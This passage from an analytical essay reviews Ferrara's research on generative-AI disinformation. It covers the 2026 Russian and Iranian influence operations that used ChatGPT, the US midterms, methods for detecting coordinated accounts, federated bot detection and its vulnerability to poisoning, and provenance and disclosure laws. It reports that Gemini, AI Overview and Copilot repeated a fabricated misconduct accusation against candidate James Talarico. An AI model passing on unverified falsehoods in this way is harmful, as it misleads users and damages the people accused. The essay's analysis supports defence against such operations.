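Forgery easy: P(bribe | video) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 36%

Knowing that forgery is easy makes the recording less convincing to this voter, even if the video is genuine in both cases and nobody has fooled the voter before.

In August 2024, Donald Trump claimed that AI had generated a picture of the crowd at a Kamala Harris rally. According to F5, forensic experts agreed the images were genuine. The episode shows that politicians will try to dismiss real images as AI-generated, but it doesn't show how many people believed the claim.

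Voters who distrust every video are hard to fool with a deepfake, so if the paradox comes fully true, it weakens the threat Ferrara warned about in 2024. Credulity and cynicism could still grow together if people accept fakes that suit their side and dismiss real recordings that don't. His advice to adopt "default skepticism" helps if people apply it to unverified stories, as he recommended, but does harm if they extend it to everything.

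Several parts of the argument are testable.

| Prediction | Possible test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| People increasingly reject genuine recordings | Each year, show new samples of people a mix of genuine and fake clips | They accept genuine clips as often as before |
| Calling true evidence fake protects the guilty | Compare politicians who deny a real scandal with politicians who stay silent | Both lose the same amount of support |
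| Verification becomes more expensive | Track the hours that newsrooms or courts spend authenticating recordings | The time per recording stays level or falls |

Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran a version of the second test in *The Liar's Dividend*, which reports five survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians who falsely dismissed a real scandal as misinformation kept more support than those who stayed silent or apologised. The tactic worked against written reports but largely failed against video, and it did not reduce people's general trust in the media. These results support Ferrara's warning about denial, but not yet his warning about a collapse of trust in recordings. The researchers ran the experiments before convincing video generators were widely available, so the result for video may not hold today.

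Ferrara's broadest claim, that society may discount digital evidence altogether, is harder to test because he gives no date or threshold for it.

### The operations and midterms of 2026

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two campaigns whose operators had used ChatGPT. It named the Russian one "Dark Clark" and the Iranian one "Bogus Bylines".

The Russian operators ran a supposed research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), local employees apparently did its research in good faith, without knowing who ran it. The operators also used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the resulting claims spread far enough to prompt official denials.

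The operators said in internal reports that they had posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) found that a Peruvian outlet had reported one of these events and that a Polish member of the European Parliament responded to news of it. OpenAI considered this the widest-reaching operation it had seen so far. But the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, in which they sometimes took credit for events they had not caused.

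The Iranian campaign allows a rare comparison between two of Ferrara's routes, synthetic identities and mass commenting. Its operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, which gave them access to existing audiences. One outlet had almost two million Facebook followers. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which had no existing audience and attracted few likes, views or replies.

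Linvill told NPR that AI helped the Iranians write well enough for legitimate outlets to publish their work, which a similar operation would have struggled to do a few years earlier. OpenAI judged overall that both campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", and that AI had made some of the work easier. OpenAI has an interest in playing down the danger of its own product and sees only the operators who use it, but the details it published fit that judgement.

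AI was much more visible in the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026 than it had been in 2024, partly because campaigns used it openly. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reports that this spending was more than 3,000 times that of the 2024 cycle, which implies less than about $62,000 in 2024. Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads. Ferrara's four routes mostly involve covert deception, so they don't describe this open use well.

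Drozdiak (2026), in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*, reported in mid-October that all three countries were using generative AI to plan propaganda campaigns, with Russia the most aggressive around the midterms. A day later, Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Russian operators were using bots to inflate the view counts of posts such as AI-made clips in which Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts, Cher and other celebrities appeared to attack Democrats. Inflating view counts doesn't require a language model, and it closely resembles the false popularity tactic that Ferrara and colleagues described in 2014.

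On 20 October a video, probably AI-generated, falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, of misconduct. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, more than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. That figure may be too high, given the reports of inflated view counts. Researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russian group known for fake whistleblower videos.

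The next day, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the accusation to users. Ferrara had considered chatbots that impersonate campaigns or election services in his revised paper, but these three were legitimate products that passed on a new falsehood before reliable reports about it existed. They gave the operation some of the distribution and credibility that Nimmo had thought propagandists lacked.

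The most prominent rumours about voting itself relied on real events. Open Measures' *After the Vote* describes thousands of accounts that treated power outages and machine errors as signs of a plot against Republican voters. The rumours subsided after Trump said he was willing to accept the results. Democrats, the targets of the Russian videos, did better than the polls had suggested and won both chambers of Congress. Any damage from the videos was therefore too small to prevent a national victory, although it could still have mattered in a single close race. After the vote, Bode and Groome (2026) wrote in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* that fundamental questions about the technology's effectiveness remained open.

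Votes and beliefs may also be the wrong measure of success. Interviewed in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), Linvill and Warren described a new study of 11 false stories that Storm-1516 spread about Zelenskyy's supposed luxury purchases. Each story contained a word that people had almost never used in connection with him, such as "Cartier". The researchers measured the share of X posts mentioning Zelenskyy that also contained that word, before and after the story appeared. In the week after its release, a story accounted for an average of 8% of the conversation about him.

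Linvill argues that changing what people talk about can be as powerful as changing what they think, partly because policymakers may mistake the conversation for public opinion. The study is good evidence that a fabricated story can take up a lot of attention. But the count includes people who mentioned a story to mock or debunk it, and the Russians usually spread the stories through social media influencers, a method that doesn't depend on AI.

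## The countermeasures Ferrara proposes

Ferrara's proposals have changed along with his account of the threat. In 2023 he mainly wanted better ways to find bots. By January 2026 he put more weight on authenticating genuine messages, which can help even when fakes go undetected.

### Finding accounts that act together

Fluent text has weakened detectors that judge an account by its writing, so Ferrara's group looks for accounts that behave too much alike. It makes no difference to the method whether software or a person runs them. Cinus, Luceri and Minici (2024), in *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity*, a study Ferrara co-wrote, used a version based on shared links:

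1. List the web links that each account posted. Drop accounts with fewer than ten different links, and drop links that are very rare or very common.
2. Give more weight to the links that fewer accounts posted.
3. Calculate how similar each pair of accounts is, from 0 (no links in common) to 1 (the same links in the same proportions).
4. Connect similar accounts in a network, then delete the weak connections and the accounts on the edges.
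5. Treat the tight clusters that remain as suspects, and inspect them by hand.

The weighting in the second step does much of the work. In a common version, a link's weight is ln(N/n), where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that posted the link. Among 1,000 accounts, a newspaper article that 200 of them posted has a weight of 1.6, while an obscure page that only five posted has a weight of 5.3. Suppose accounts A and B both post the article and the obscure page. Account C posts the article and a different page, also with a weight of 5.3. A and B have a similarity of 1, but for A and C it is:

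similarity(A, C) = (1.6 × 1.6) / (1.6² + 5.3²) = 0.08

Half of C's links match A's, but the match counts for little because so many other people posted the same article.

For the fourth step, Cinus and colleagues use eigenvector centrality, which is high for an account that resembles many other accounts with high centrality. They raised the cut-offs for similarity and centrality together until every remaining cluster was densely connected.

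The link method still works on fluent text because it ignores the wording. A language model can phrase a thousand posts differently, but they all need the same address if they are meant to send readers to one website. An operator can evade the method by leaving out the links, as the Telegram experiments showed.

A second version compares the meaning of posts, so that simple rewording doesn't hide a match. Cinus and colleagues connected two accounts only if the average similarity of their posts, compared within one-day windows, was at least 0.95. The AI campaigners in the simulation by Orlando and colleagues scored about 0.9. The two studies may not measure similarity in the same way, but a 0.95 threshold could miss a campaign run by language models.

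### What the method found in 2024

*Uncovering Coordinated Cross-Platform Information Operations* (Minici, Luceri and colleagues, 2024), another study from Ferrara's group, applied the link method to 832,535 election tweets from May 2024. The similarity network contained about 2,000 accounts. Keeping only those above the 99th percentile for centrality left 34 accounts, which promoted Donald Trump and conservative news sites.

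The manual check produced the best evidence. Fifteen of the 34 profiles contained the same sentence, including the misspelling "clik". Two of the four websites the accounts promoted were copies of each other. By 20 September, X had suspended only eight of the accounts.

Someone almost certainly ran many of these accounts together, but the study doesn't identify who. The motive could have been commercial, since copied websites with sensational headlines can also earn advertising money. The network's reach is also unclear. Lee (2024), in *Researchers uncover an information operation threatening the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election*, quotes Luceri as saying X users shared the suspicious sites thousands of times a day. The 34 accounts posted only 692 links to them in the May sample, so if Luceri's figure is right, either the network was much larger or many other users shared the links.

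Minici and colleagues report that the method had a precision above 99% on past operations that others had verified, meaning that almost every account it flagged belonged to one. This precision may not carry over to new data, because a cut-off at the 99th percentile always leaves some accounts above it, even in a month with no operation. The cut-off also misses accounts in an operation if their links overlap less.

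Cinus and colleagues conducted a broader study, analyzing about 10.4 million posts made in May and June 2024 by 200,000 accounts, pages and channels on X, Telegram and Facebook. Their two methods together flagged about 1,000 of the accounts, pages and channels, or 0.5%. The groups flagged by the text method differed considerably.

| Platform | Flagged for similar text | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
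| Telegram | 57 channels | Vaccine scepticism, conspiracy theories, US and foreign politics |
| X | 221 accounts | Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s candidacy, a Democratic primary in New York, other political disputes |
| Facebook | 16 accounts | Mostly left-leaning news |

All 16 Facebook accounts belonged to The Young Turks, an established media network. A media company can be expected to post the same material on several of its own pages, and the researchers found almost nothing misleading there. The link method also flagged 19 accounts on X that had posted 880 links to Fox News and only 13 to the next most common site. A group of keen Fox readers might post links in a similar pattern.

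The Telegram results are more worrying. Flagged channels made up about 1% of the channels observed but posted nearly half of all the links to Russian state-affiliated outlets. None of the flagged channels had a known connection to a media organisation. This could be a Russian operation or a small group of enthusiasts, and the links alone aren't enough to tell which.

AI-written text was not a consistent sign of coordination. According to the researchers' classifier, flagged accounts used more AI-written text than other accounts on Telegram, less on Facebook and about the same amount on X.

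The two methods flagged almost entirely different accounts, with an overlap of 1.3% on Telegram, 0.5% on X and none on Facebook. Cinus and colleagues take this to mean that different operations use different tactics. They may be right, but the low overlap also means that neither method's results confirm the other's.

Genuine activists are particularly likely to be flagged by mistake. Members of a protest movement share the same petition and paste in text from the organisers, often within the same hour. Cinus and colleagues acknowledge that legitimate movements coordinate too. An influence operation differs because its members hide who they are or that they work together, and shared links are poor evidence of such concealment. Minici and colleagues found better evidence in the profiles and the copied websites. A platform that suspended accounts for similarity alone would silence some real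 campaigners, so the method is better suited to choosing which accounts to investigate than to deciding which to ban.

### Training one detector on several platforms

An operation may span several platforms, but each company holds only its own part of the evidence. Privacy law and commercial rivalry discourage companies from pooling user data. In 2023 Ferrara suggested federated learning, which lets them train a model together without exchanging that data.

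A central server sends every platform the same model. Each platform trains it on its own labelled accounts and sends back only the changes to the model's internal numbers. The server averages the changes and distributes the improved model, and the cycle repeats. In the standard version:

new model = old model + Σ (n_k / n) × Δ_k

Here Δ_k is the change from platform k, n_k is the number of training examples it has, and n is the total across all platforms.

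Ferrara's evidence that federated learning can detect bots was weak. He wrote that Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2020) had proposed a federated bot detector and shown that it was effective, but their paper, *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings*, is about attacks on federated learning itself. A "sybil" in their work is a fake participant in the training, which may explain the confusion. Elsewhere in the same article, Ferrara correctly cited them on the method's limitations. He also credited Nguyen and colleagues (2021) with a federated bot detector, but the title in his reference list is that of a survey of federated learning for the Internet of things.

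The attack paper still matters for his proposal. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018), an earlier version of it, describes an experiment in which the same researchers trained a model to recognise handwritten digits with ten honest participants, each holding examples of one digit. They then added fake participants that labelled every 1 as a 7. With one fake participant, the model misread 35.9% of the 1s as 7s, and with two it misread 96.2%. Accuracy on the other digits fell by less than two percentage points, so the damage would have been easy to overlook.

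A bot operator who joined the training in this way could teach a shared detector to classify the operator's accounts as human. The risk is small if only a few large companies that know each other take part, and greater if anyone can join. Fung and colleagues proposed a defence that reduces the influence of participants whose updates are suspiciously alike. This defence closely resembles the coordination method, and a more careful attacker could likewise try to evade it by making the updates differ.

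Federated bot detectors already exist. *FedACK* (2023) describes one that its developers tested by dividing two Twitter datasets among simulated platforms. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Federated Social Bot Detection via Cooperative Reinforced Contrastive Adversarial Distillation*, also split up two standard datasets to test theirs. Their detector beat other federated ones and came close to published results from detectors trained on pooled data. They leave for future work the case Ferrara had in mind, in which platforms record different kinds of information about their users. Federated learning also doesn't correct bad labels, so if the participating companies mistake the same sort of people for bots, the shared model will too.

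### Identity checks, labels and watermarks

The remedies in *GenAI Against Humanity* apply to people and content instead of networks. Ferrara listed proof of identity, labels and disclaimers on AI-generated material, digital watermarks, and provenance records, which show where an item came from and how it has changed. He said their main limitation is that most work only for "complying actors", people willing to follow the rules.

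A campaign that openly uses AI can label its advertisements as AI-generated, but a covert operator has good reason not to. If people get used to seeing labels, they may mistake an unlabelled fake for genuine content.

A watermark is harder to leave out because the AI system adds it automatically, for example as a hidden pattern in an image. Software designed to detect the pattern can then recognise the output. But Ferrara accepted in 2026 that people can remove or weaken watermarks, and that many generators don't add them. Someone who runs a freely available model on their own computer can choose one that adds no watermark. A watermark can therefore show that an item came from a particular AI system, but a missing watermark is very weak evidence that an item wasn't made with AI.

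Proof of identity would make botnets more expensive. If every account needed a different verified person, an operator could no longer create a thousand accounts with a program. But the operator could still buy or rent accounts from real people, and employees like those of the Internet Research Agency could pass a check in their own names. Generative AI also weakens some of the checks. Ferrara's 2026 paper describes how Reddit users showed in January 2024 that they could generate both an invented person and the pictures that supposedly proved that person's identity.

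Verifying users' identities could seriously weaken anonymity. Dissidents, whistleblowers and people hiding from abusive partners often have good reasons not to give a platform their names, and a database of verified identities is an attractive target for hackers and governments. Ferrara doesn't discuss this risk in his list. A separate service could reduce it by confirming that each account belongs to a different person without telling the platform who that person is, though users would have to trust the service. Checks limited to certain roles seem easier to justify. A newspaper that verified its freelance contributors might have stopped the seven journalists the Iranian operators invented in 2026, and readers could have stayed anonymous.

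### From spotting fakes to verifying what is true

Provenance, the last item on the 2024 list, became central to Ferrara's proposals in January 2026. A camera or publisher calculates a short digital fingerprint of a file and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the file and whether it has changed since. Later editors can add their own signed entries to the file's record.

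The signature doesn't prove that the picture shows a real event, because someone could photograph a fake on a screen. Ferrara also notes that an attacker may have tampered with the camera, that reposting a file can strip its provenance data, and that many viewers have no easy way to check that data. He concludes that provenance can raise confidence in signed material but is little help in judging unsigned material. He would therefore use it first where authenticity matters most, in official announcements, election information, widely read news and evidence for courts.

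Authenticating genuine messages reverses the task of bot detection as it was framed in 2014. A detector has to keep up with every new method of deception, while an election office that signs its own announcements only has to protect its key and teach people where to look. New Hampshire voters who received the cloned Biden call could have checked an authenticated election website, but they would have had to doubt the call first, which a convincing fake is designed to prevent.

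Ferrara wants institutions to replace "artifact-based trust", which relies on how an item looks or sounds, with "process-based trust", which relies on auditable procedures. His clearest example is a fraud in Hong Kong in early 2024, when an employee joined what seemed to be a video meeting with senior colleagues and then transferred large sums to the fraudsters. A rule that someone must confirm every large transfer through a separate channel would have given the company another chance to stop the fraud, however realistic the faces were. Similarly, a reporter with a leaked recording would establish who made it and who has handled it since.

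The approach favours people who already have access to secure systems. A bystander who films misconduct at a polling station on an old phone may have a genuine video with no signature. If newsrooms and courts discount the video because it is unsigned, they cause the loss of trust in true evidence that Ferrara fears. He recognises the problem and asks for accessible ways to authenticate material and procedures for disputed evidence, but he doesn't say how these would work.

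Ferrara proposes that platforms limit how far their algorithms promote unverified media during elections and crises, restrict how often new accounts can post, and add a step before people share something that is spreading unusually fast. These forms of friction don't require a platform to know whether a particular video is fake.

A simple model shows why a small obstacle could have a large effect. Suppose each share of a video leads to 1.5 more shares on average. The video keeps spreading until it runs out of people to reach. If an extra confirmation step puts off 40% of sharers, each share leads to only 0.9 more, and the chain dies out:

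total shares per original share = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10

Friction does less against a video posted by an influencer with millions of followers, which can reach a large audience without being reshared. Software can also click through a confirmation step. Friction slows genuine footage of breaking news too, so someone has to decide when an election or crisis justifies it. Ferrara doesn't estimate how much it would help. It could still have helped against the false video about James Talarico, which spread widely within a day, because friction takes effect before anyone has checked a video.

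Ferrara also proposes measures of progress, including the share of widely seen media with verifiable provenance, the time a correction takes to reach the people who saw the falsehood, and the burden that checks place on honest users. These measures would be more useful for evaluating his 2026 proposals than another accuracy score for a bot detector.

### Disclosure and accountability in law

In *Charting the Landscape*, Ferrara called for laws that require people to disclose AI-generated content and that penalize making and spreading deepfakes. His narrower 2026 proposals would require disclosure in synthetic political advertising and automated outreach to voters, quick responses to impersonation, and minimum authentication standards for official election messages.

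The European Union has gone further towards his earlier position. Article 50 of its AI Act requires companies to mark the output of generative AI in a way that software can detect. Since August 2026, anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake has also had to disclose that it is artificial, with lighter requirements for obvious satire and art. Professional users must also disclose AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. That exception could cover articles like those the Iranian operators placed, since the outlets' editors presumably reviewed them. Since October 2025, a separate EU regulation has required paid political advertisements to name their sponsors, whether or not AI was used to make them.

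The United States appears to have no general federal requirement to label AI-generated campaign material, but the Federal Communications Commission ruled in February 2024 that existing restrictions on artificial voices in phone calls apply to AI-cloned voices. More than two dozen states have laws on election deepfakes, and many of these laws require a label or prohibit deceptive material shortly before a vote. Constitutional protection of political speech limits what states can require or prohibit. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws on election deepfakes, one of them on free speech grounds.

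Disclosure laws are best suited to the open use of AI that became common in the 2026 midterms, because the groups that bought the advertising can be identified and located, and have reason to avoid fines. These laws do little to deter a Russian group like Storm-1516, whose members are unlikely to face an American or European court.

Authorities can act more easily against the companies that carry the material than against the people behind it. Ferrara points out that after the New Hampshire call, US authorities also took action against the telephone provider that transmitted it. A provider can check who its customers are and block suspicious traffic, even when authorities can't reach the person behind a call. This approach would be harder to apply to social media, since platforms carry far more political speech and would have an incentive to remove legitimate posts to avoid penalties.
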